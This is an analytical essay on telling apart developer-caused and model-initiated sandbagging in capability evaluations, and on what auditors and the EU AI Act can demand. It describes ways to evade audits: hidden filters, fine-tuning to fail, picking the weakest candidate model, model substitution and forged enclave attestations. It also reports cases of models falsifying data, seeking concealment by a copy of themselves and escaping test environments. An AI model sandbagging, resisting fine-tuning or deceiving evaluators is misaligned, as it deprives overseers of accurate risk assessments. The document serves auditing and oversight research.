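Employees and their internal messages are the hardest evidence for outside assessors to reach at OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

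According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that. An OpenAI employee could tell Apollo the truth, as a Volkswagen employee told the regulator, and point it towards the right records, but Apollo could not publish the statement without corroboration. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and thinks this could discourage other employees from speaking.

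The published assignments at OpenAI also concentrate on what models might do against their developer's wishes. thezvi notes that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might come across a dataset of deliberately wrong answers while studying training incentives, but no assessor's stated task is to find out whether OpenAI lowered a model's score on purpose. METR's assignment at Anthropic covers the company's safety practices as well as its models, so METR has more scope to look into whether Anthropic has done this.

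## Who must be trusted under each form of access

An evaluator who suspects the model, rather than its developer, of sandbagging can use the developer as a source of evidence. The developer did not choose the low score, usually wants to know the truth, and keeps records that the model normally could not have altered. It does have a stake in the result, since a finding of sandbagging could delay a release, but it has little to gain by handing over a false checkpoint or log.

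An evaluator who suspects the developer is in a much worse position, because the suspect supplies the model, the interface for testing it and the records of how it was made. Often the suspect also sets the terms. The outside investigation at OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face covered only seven questions agreed in advance, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

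The evaluator usually doesn't know at the start whether to suspect the developer or the model. Evidence that depends on the developer's honesty can count against the model, but only after the evaluator has cleared the developer using other evidence.

### Black-box access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that questions and answers alone are a poor basis for an audit. A finite number of questions can reveal problems but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none. Auditors choose the questions, so they tend to find the problems they thought of. They also cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it, or fine-tune the model to bring out a dormant skill. A developer who knows the test can change the system's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

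Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reply that black-box access is the minimum every auditor should have, though not always enough. Their main reason is that auditors can definitively attribute the evidence to the system they are testing. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so none of these shows how the model on sale behaves. Cen and Alur add that human recruiters could misreport whom they would hire, whereas the results of black-box audits of AI systems are "guaranteed to be faithful" to what the system would do in practice.

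Sandbagging breaks that guarantee, because a developer can give the auditor a different system from the one it gives customers, and a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. The reply is much stronger for high scores, because if a model answers difficult virology questions correctly, no training record can show that it lacks the knowledge. Cen and Alur also acknowledge that black-box audits cannot reveal what developers intended.

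A dishonest provider may need to change very little to mislead an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta monitored the keywords that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam advertisements. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner service than the public did. Godinot and colleagues calculated that in a fairness audit of 400 queries, split equally between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a disparity of 0.01.

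Similar arithmetic applies to capability tests. If a model would answer a share $s$ of $n$ questions correctly and the threshold is $\tau$, the developer has to spoil about $(s-\tau)n$ answers. For a model that would get 54% of 400 questions right, with a threshold of 50%, that is 16 answers. The evaluator can include $k$ check questions to which it already knows the model's real answers, perhaps from an ordinary customer account. If the developer spoils $m$ answers at random and cannot recognise the checks, the chance of catching it is about

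$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

With 20 checks, this is 56%. But the public version may refuse dangerous questions, which would leave the evaluator with no reliable checks.

Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer many more questions than the audit uses. A cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve only the answers it needs, without the provider learning which they are. To alter the result, the provider has to falsify many more answers, which makes the falsification easier to detect. The protocol is less useful against a lock or filter that covers a whole subject, because such a lock or filter would spoil the answers to all the questions.

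### White-box access

Internal information makes a false answer harder to construct. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* tested this on 1,500 small classifiers. A detector had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. When the detector saw only the final prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.5, the level of guessing, regardless of its data and compute. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. Internal information helps because a developer has to make false activations fit the question, as well as making the answer look plausible. The same reason probably applies to language models, although these classifiers took only five input values, far fewer than a language model does.

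Where the model runs matters as much as what the evaluator can see. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. This protects the developer's secrets, but an auditor who suspects the developer must still make most of the assumptions that black-box access requires, because the developer's software carries out each procedure and reports the result. An auditor who ordered fine-tuning and saw no improvement could not be sure that the developer had fine-tuned the model.

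An evaluator that runs the weights on its own machines can rule out a filter or hidden prompt, but it cannot rule out that the developer substituted a different model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that tests based only on outputs often have limited robustness against realistic substitution attempts. The evaluator also has to assume that the model did not resist fine-tuning and that its own staff chose the right demonstrations. The auditors of Oak failed to choose the right ones.

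Probes add little certainty because they can fail on types of lie they weren't trained on. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, probes trained on one type of lie had an average AUROC of 0.99 on that type but only 0.67 on others. In one of the other types, which closely resembles sandbagging, a model under pressure to avoid harm chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. On Llama 70B, the probe scored 0.49 on this type, no better than guessing, and giving it more of the model's internals slightly lowered its score.

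### Training-record access

Training records can show who caused a low score, but only if they are genuine, complete and cover the right period. Repeating parts of the training can expose some forgeries. Even an honest and complete account of one model's training can mislead if the developer leaves out the models it rejected.

Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, distinguish two ways a developer can get a model that gives the answers it wants. In hard manipulation, the developer edits the parameters of a trained model. In soft manipulation, it trains many models by defensible methods and keeps one that gives those answers. The researchers assume that developers will avoid outright lies, because the penalties can be severe, but will describe what they did in vague terms such as "model search".

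Hard and soft manipulation can both pass an audit based on documents and black-box tests. With the training data and code, an auditor can detect hard manipulation, since these reveal the original model, but not soft manipulation, because retraining the chosen model from the same code and data gives the same result. To detect soft manipulation, the auditor also needs a model-selection plan that the developer registered before training.

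Chou and colleagues studied small predictive models in areas such as credit and reoffending. A developer could do something similar with a language model by training 20 candidates and submitting the one that does worst on a dangerous-capability test. If scores are normally distributed between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of the 20 will average about 5.6 points below the mean. Submitting that model would be sandbagging if better elicitation could recover the difference, or if the developer then sold a different candidate. If the submitted model is in fact weaker and is also the one on sale, the score is accurate.

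Even complete records may not explain model-initiated sandbagging, if the disposition formed gradually in ordinary training.

| Access | Assumed about the developer | Assumed about the model | Assumed about the evaluator | Developer-induced sandbagging that could pass | Model-initiated sandbagging that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Serves the same model to everyone, with no hidden prompt and no software that recognises the test | Does not recognise the test, or tries its best anyway | Asks the right questions in enough formats | Almost any method | Consistent failure with no visible plan |
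| White-box, on the developer's machines | As above, and carries out each procedure honestly | Does not resist fine-tuning | Has good demonstrations and enough time | Substitution or falsified results | Resistance to training, or a skill nobody tested |
| White-box, on the evaluator's machines | Supplied the weights that it sells | Does not resist fine-tuning | Has good demonstrations, enough time and suitable hardware | Substitution, or a lock that survives fine-tuning | As above |
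| Training records as well | Supplied complete, genuine files, including rejected candidates | Did not influence the records | Can find a small cause in a very large archive | Deleted files, unwritten plans, selection among candidates | A disposition with no identifiable cause |

For white-box access, the last two columns cover only cases in which the skill itself stays hidden.

### WordMill's persuasion score

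Suppose the EU AI Office restricts models that score above 50 on its persuasion test. WordMill's model, Mill-1, scores 80 in the company's private tests. WordMill then fine-tunes it to do badly, and it scores 35 on the Office's test.

With black-box access, the office sees only some unconvincing political arguments. It might try a test with a different design, which could reveal the skill if WordMill trained the model to fail only on the official one. If the training was broader, the new score will be low too. The office then asks WordMill whether it suppressed the skill, and Mill-1 goes on sale after WordMill says no.

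With white-box access, the office fine-tunes Mill-1 on a few persuasive essays and the score rises to 75. The office has good reason to restrict the model, but it cannot prove that WordMill was responsible. WordMill can say that it is surprised too and that the model must have been holding back on its own, and the weights may contain no evidence against this.

The training records could contradict WordMill's account. They might include the private score of 80, a dataset of weak arguments and a short training job a few days later. If WordMill were guilty, it would try to remove all three. The office would then depend on whatever evidence WordMill had missed, such as a billing entry for the job or an employee's memory of it.

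Suppose instead that WordMill is innocent, and Mill-1 scored 35 because it recognised the test and held back. The office sees the same score and weak arguments. This time WordMill wants to help, and it can supply the model's raw chain of thought and examples of Mill-1 persuading people during ordinary use, which a black-box tester could not otherwise get. If the office has the weights, WordMill's engineers can help it fine-tune them. Fine-tuning raises the score to 75 as before, unless Mill-1 resists it.

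WordMill then opens its records, which contain no dataset of weak arguments. But a guilty company that had deleted such a dataset could show the same records. An innocent developer may therefore struggle to clear itself if it starts collecting proof only after the accusation. WordMill would be in a better position if it had given an outsider fingerprints of its checkpoints during training, kept job logs that its staff could not edit, and left its employees free to talk to the office.

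### Two scales for access and assurance

Evaluators and developers have lacked a common way to describe how much access an evaluation involved. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for dangerous-capability evaluations. One of these levels, grey-box access, gives evaluators a partial view of the model's internals.

AL1 provides black-box access and minimal information. The evaluator gets earlier checkpoints, the chain of thought, a version of the model not trained to refuse, and at least 20 business days. It can therefore check whether an earlier checkpoint scored higher, which is useful evidence about the origin of any sandbagging. But it receives only assertions about the developer's internal tests, sometimes just yes-or-no answers. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log probabilities, and descriptions of how the developer ran its tests. AL3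 adds full access to activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, the developer's complete internal reports, and more time.

Charnock and colleagues thought companies could already provide AL2. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Evaluation periods were often shorter than 20 days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AL3 would help most with model-initiated sandbagging, but it does not require proof that the developer's information is genuine.

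A second proposal from the same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that rate an audit by how much it verifies. The costs and dates in the table are the paper's rough estimates from January, and the last two dates assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Main access | What it could miss | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
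| AAL-1 | API access to several versions, chain of thought, switches for safety filters, written statements from the company | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed systems, any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
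| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed computing accounts, relevant internal messages, authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

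AAL-2 auditors investigate sandbagging with access to the model's internals. They also repeat some of the company's own evaluations and check statistically that the audited model is the one on sale. But they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so AAL-2 is much better suited to detecting sandbagging by the model than by a developer who arranged the low score and prepared for the audit.

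AAL-3 should detect most concealment. Its accounting of computing use is meant to reveal undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but fine-tuning a model to fail can take a tiny fraction of the computing used in its main training, so it could fall below that size. An auditor at this level might be more likely to find a plan to do this in internal messages. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

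Only AAL-4 is designed to withstand a well-resourced company that is determined to cheat, and to detect even fairly small hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues wrote that AAL-4 "appears infeasible today". They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even an AAL-2 audit would rely largely on trusting the developer not to have made its model sandbag.

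### Moving trust to someone else

Some technical and institutional arrangements reduce an evaluator's reliance on the developer, but each adds reliance on somebody else.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Its chip can sign an attestation, a statement of exactly what software it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves for evaluations in which the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. Customers can later receive attestations that their answers came from the same model.

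This would prevent a developer from reading the questions in advance, altering the result or selling a different model under the audited one's name. It would not reveal a password lock, because the locked model would fail inside the enclave too. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B at about a hundredth of the speed of an ordinary graphics chip and 21.7 times the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected specialised chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

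Enclaves move trust to the company that makes the hardware, which is a problem if the audited developer owns the machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker must place a small device between a memory chip and its slot and compromise the operating system's kernel. This would be hard for an outside hacker, but a developer has physical access to its own servers and controls their software. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they could extract the secret keys that sign attestations and then run AI programs without the protection. A dishonest developer could use such keys to falsely attest that a test ran inside an enclave.

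The evaluator could instead put the enclave in a data centre that the developer does not control, but would then have to trust the operator. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But one compromised enclave would be enough to leak the model or the questions. At AAL-4, inspectors would also take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, so the audit would depend on their skill and on how they chose the samples.

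Several independent auditors are harder to deceive or influence than one. If three auditors each had a 60% chance of discovering a concealment, and those chances were independent, all three would miss it only about 6% of the time. The chances would not be independent if all three auditors used the same interface and the same edited records. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the AAL-4 teams to have no shared dependencies. AAL-3 assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent, and requires that someone other than the audited company pays.

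Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, and bounties for those who disclose computing use that the company has not accounted for. The evaluator relies on someone knowing about the developer's plan to sandbag, being willing to speak and telling the truth. Bounties could also attract false reports. Whistleblowers are much less useful against model-initiated sandbagging, because there may be no employee who knows about it.

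### Secrecy and security

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. A stolen frontier model would give a competitor or a hostile government the results of an enormous investment, without the safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers into seven categories, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts. In one of the paper's examples, Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, and the whole model, including the weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

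Even limited access carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues note that log probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and that an evaluator who works for several companies could carry knowledge between them. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

Casper and colleagues answer that other industries handle comparable secrets. Auditors could develop their methods on a mock model, then submit the code to run on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional penalties could deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, because competing developers regularly try to recruit them. Hurel and colleagues also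 reject blanket restrictions, and recommend protections matched to each risk, such as accounts that expire.

These answers are persuasive when the model is suspected of sandbagging, but if the suspect is the developer, the arrangements that best protect its secrets often leave it in control of the evidence. An auditor's code still runs on the developer's machines, and the developer chooses what to put in a secure room at its offices. A neutral facility could protect both sides better, but the developer would have to let a copy of its weights leave the building.

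Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without an adequate reason, as accounting standards allow. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test in which the starting hypothesis acts as a legal presumption. If auditors presume that a low score is genuine, a guilty developer gains by withholding incriminating evidence. Withholding evidence hurts a developer that has to show the score is genuine, but an innocent developer with poor records may also fail to show this.

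### When AI agents prepare the records

A developer's records are useful evidence against a model because the model usually had no part in making them. But if AI agents write the training code, prepare the data, run the tests and summarise the logs, even an honest developer may hand over records that the suspected model helped to write.

Suppose WordMill uses copies of Mill-1 to prepare the fine-tuning data for Mill-2, and one copy fills the persuasion section with weak arguments. An auditor later finds the dataset. In the earlier worked example, finding such a dataset was 30 times as likely if the developer was responsible as if the model was. If AI agents prepared the data, the probability of finding it when the model was responsible might rise from 0.02 to 0.3, and the ratio would fall from 30 to 2.

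The categories of developer-induced and model-initiated sandbagging also fit this case badly. The strategy came from Mill-1, whose own score is not in question. Mill-2 learned it from the examples it received, and neither Mill-2 nor WordMill chose it.

There is already some evidence that agents might do this. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in a simulated project run by Apollo Research. According to OpenAI, the model also tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Neither case involved lowering a capability score.

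An agent can cause the problem without hidden aims. Chou and colleagues warn that a coding agent with simple instructions to compare models and optimise a metric could select models in the same way as a dishonest company. If a manager at WordMill tells an agent to get Mill-2 through the persuasion evaluation, the agent might train 20 candidates and submit the least persuasive. The manager may have wanted better safeguards or may have kept the instruction vague on purpose, and the record would contain the same instruction in both cases.

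A developer can make such cases easier to investigate by saving every agent's instructions and full transcripts where no agent can alter them. The computing cluster's scheduler should log the jobs, so that the record does not depend on what agents report about their own work. Before the agents start, people can also register the plan for choosing a model, and they can rebuild a sample of the data themselves to check it.

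The archive may be too large for people to read without help from AI. Chou and colleagues cite research in which language models often failed to detect sabotaged models. A copy of the suspect model would be a particularly poor choice for the task because it might share whatever aim led to the sabotage. A model from another developer is less likely to share that aim, but using one means showing the records to a competitor's system. An older model from the same company avoids that disclosure but may not be capable enough to notice what a newer one has hidden.

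## What the law lets evaluators demand

Most of the evaluators described so far saw what a developer had agreed to show them. In the European Union, a regulator can now compel developers to give some access. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have extra duties to evaluate their models and reduce the risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this category currently means models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

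### Access to the model

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance, if the information the office has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A suspiciously low score on a dangerous-capability test could fit either ground. Before requesting access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing. This would help an honest developer explain a strange result, but it would also warn a dishonest developer that the office might evaluate its model.

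Article 92 covers access through APIs, source code and other "appropriate technical means". Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, the Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The developer must remove any constraint that materially impedes the evaluation, which should rule out a filter on the evaluator's account.

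The regulation does not name fine-tuning or training data. Modifying the system state during an interaction would naturally cover removing a hidden system prompt or altering activations, but whether it covers further training is less clear. The Commission would still have a good argument for fine-tuning, because the list is not exhaustive and developers' employees routinely fine-tune models. Its argument for training data is weaker, since Article 92 concerns access to the model, and a developer could reply that the data are not part of the model.

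The regulation also does not specify where the model runs. Each access decision must set the technical conditions, so the Commission could demand a copy of the weights or accept tests on the developer's machines, where it would have to trust the developer's software. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements.

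The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluation. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions, but the logs might later have shown which checkpoint answered them, so the Commission would be wise to record a fingerprint of the model first.

### Who the independent experts are

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, recruit through an open call, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. When assessing an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with the developer or one of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months.

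This could be awkward for the most experienced organisations. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with frontier developers for their embedded assessments. Under the regulation, the Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert. A developer under investigation may still submit objections to an expert, and a recent contract with a rival would be an obvious objection.

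### Records and staff

Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's compliance documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This is the most likely legal route to training data, job logs and internal test scores. Its weakness is that the developer searches its own files and decides which material falls within the request.

Inspectors depend less on the developer when they can search its files themselves. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, added Article 75a to the Act in July 2026. The article lets officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order a company to preserve documents. Internal records and one employee's account were decisive in the Volkswagen case, and Article 75a comes closest to giving European officials access to such evidence about AI.

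But Article 75a covers AI systems, such as chatbots, and not general-purpose models as such. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Most frontier developers sell such a system, so the office could use an investigation of the chatbot to inspect them. It may use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these include enforcing the rules on models, so the evidence might be usable in a sandbagging case. A developer would probably object that the chatbot was a pretext. The office also can't enter premises outside the EU, where American developers do much of their training and keep many of their staff.

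| Evidence | Legal route | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, source code, hosting infrastructure | Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 | The Commission needs a ground for an evaluation |
| Results of fine-tuning | Probably the same | The regulation does not name it |
| Training data, job logs, internal scores | Article 91 request | The developer selects the files |
| Messages, interviews, copies made by inspectors | Article 75a | AI systems only, and premises in the EU |
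| Order to preserve records | Article 75a | AI systems only |

### What refusal costs

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access, ignores a request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to breaches of the Act's other rules on models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 has no 1% tier. A different article sets a 1% limit for misleading information from providers of AI systems.

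The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of sales. If releasing a model would raise a developer's revenue by a tenth, a delay of about three and a half months would lose the developer as much revenue as the maximum fine. If the developer thought it had only a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected fine would equal the revenue lost in about three weeks of delay. A fine alone might therefore not deter a developer that expected a long delay.

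Losing access to the market is probably the greater threat. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting on the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continued, the day it ended. A request for information or access restarts the period, up to a total of ten years in most cases. The Commission can also reopen a closed case in which it relied on misleading information, which would help if an employee came forward late.

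### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models, and in November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. Journalists would be much less likely to notice a low score on a confidential test.

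Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. The planned cases concern the AI agent escapes, not sandbagging.

Staffing may limit how much of this power the office can use. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Access can also be slow even when a developer grants it. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only after three months (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

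### The Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) supplies much of the detail that the AI Act leaves out about how to test a model properly. Under its Appendix 3, signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and "model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". Their elicitation must be at least as good as that of the people likely to misuse the model. The appendix lists methods such as fine-tuning, better tools and more computing power per question.

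Under the appendix, testers inside and outside the developer also receive, as appropriate, activations, gradients, the chain of thought, the system prompt, past results and relevant training data. They get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards too, such as one trained only to be helpful. At least 20 business days is normally an appropriate period for the tests. Developers may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's questions and answers without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to fail the tests.

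The Code is therefore more explicit than the regulation about training data, but the words "as appropriate" leave the developer room to argue. The Code is also voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and Christoph expects them to receive more requests for information.

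Developers have a reason to want a low score because a signatory need not bring in outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify for this exemption, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, within a small margin, and the developer must know of no difference between them that would materially increase the risk. A developer that had suppressed a skill would know of such a difference and could not honestly claim the exemption. If the model had sandbagged without the developer's knowledge, the developer could claim the exemption in good faith, and the model would not face the outside tests most likely to expose the sandbagging.

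Appendix 3 mentions sandbagging only as something a model does, and relies on the developer to look for it. A developer that caused the sandbagging would instead breach its general duties to test properly and report truthfully.

### American law

California and New York regulate mainly what developers disclose. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally.

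SB 53 might require developers to report model-initiated sandbagging. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days, including a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that deliberately failed an ordinary biology evaluation could meet both conditions, but a developer might dispute whether a capability test counts as a control.

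New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. It also penalises false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has no whistleblower protection, so employees in New York would rely on the state's general labour law. Neither state's law gives a regulator access to model weights comparable to that under Regulation 2026/1755.

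At the federal level, six companies agreed in a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress, none of which was law as of 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

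### Liability when the developer lowered the score

None of these laws makes sandbagging a separate offence. A case against a developer would normally rest on something it told the regulator. Suppose the AI Office asks WordMill whether it has suppressed Mill-1's skill at persuasion, and WordMill says no. The office would have to show that the answer was wrong and that WordMill was at least negligent in giving it. It would not have to prove the commercial motive, although evidence of a deliberate plan would make the breach more serious and could raise the fine.

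It is easier to prove that a developer gave a false answer than that it planned to sandbag, so the wording of the question matters. If the office asks only for Mill-1's official score, WordMill can truthfully answer 35. WordMill would find it harder to hide the plan without lying if the office asked for every internal persuasion score, with dates, and for any training that predictably lowered one. METR's checklist for Anthropic contained a question much like the one about training.

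### Liability when the model held back

A model cannot be a defendant, so a legal case can only be about what its developer did. If Mill-1 held back without WordMill's knowledge, the case depends on whether WordMill tested with due care and reported its doubts. Appendix 3 provides a natural standard of care. A developer that fine-tuned the model on good demonstrations, looked for signs of deception and told the AI Office what it could not rule out has probably met its duties, even if the score was far too low. OpenAI publicly warned that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra, and a disclosure like that would help a developer in such a case.

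The standard of care rises as testing methods improve. Taylor and colleagues showed that one demonstration from the right test could restore a hidden skill, so a developer that relied on prompting alone would now find it harder to call its testing state of the art.

A developer could be liable for sandbagging it did not intend. Mill-3 learned to score low from documents that WordMill had included in the training data by accident. Because Article 101 covers negligence, the Commission could argue that a careful developer would have found those documents. The Code lists reviews of training data among the ways to gather information about risk, though its examples are poisoning and tampering.

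### Blaming the model

A developer accused of lowering a score has good reasons to say the model did it. In California, the claim could be a complete defence, because a developer deceived by its model could have made its statements reasonably and in good faith. In the EU, it could reduce an intentional breach to a negligent one, or to no breach at all. It would also protect the credibility of everything else the developer had submitted. Testing the final weights may not be enough to refute the claim.

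A developer that claims its model sandbagged on its own would be admitting that it sells a deceptive model, which it might have to report, restrict or withdraw. The admission matters less if the developer has already replaced the model, as will often be true by the time an investigation ends.

The most useful record is a dated internal score. Suppose WordMill's files show that Mill-1 scored 80 before the official test, and the company left that score out when the office asked for all its results. WordMill's answer was then incomplete, whether or not the model later sandbagged the test on its own. The office could fine WordMill without determining whether the company or the model lowered the official score.

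To settle that question, the office would need the checkpoints, job logs, training data and serving logs from the period when the score fell. If it found a job that trained Mill-1 on weak arguments, along with messages about the threshold, WordMill's defence would fail. WordMill's best evidence would be complete logs with no such job, and warnings about the model's behaviour that it sent the office before anyone accused it.

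The Commission has to prove its case even if a guilty developer has destroyed these records. Signatories keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so missing test results could themselves count against a signatory. But the log of a short fine-tuning job might fall outside that commitment. The AI Office's explicit power to order a company to preserve such files covers AI systems, not models.
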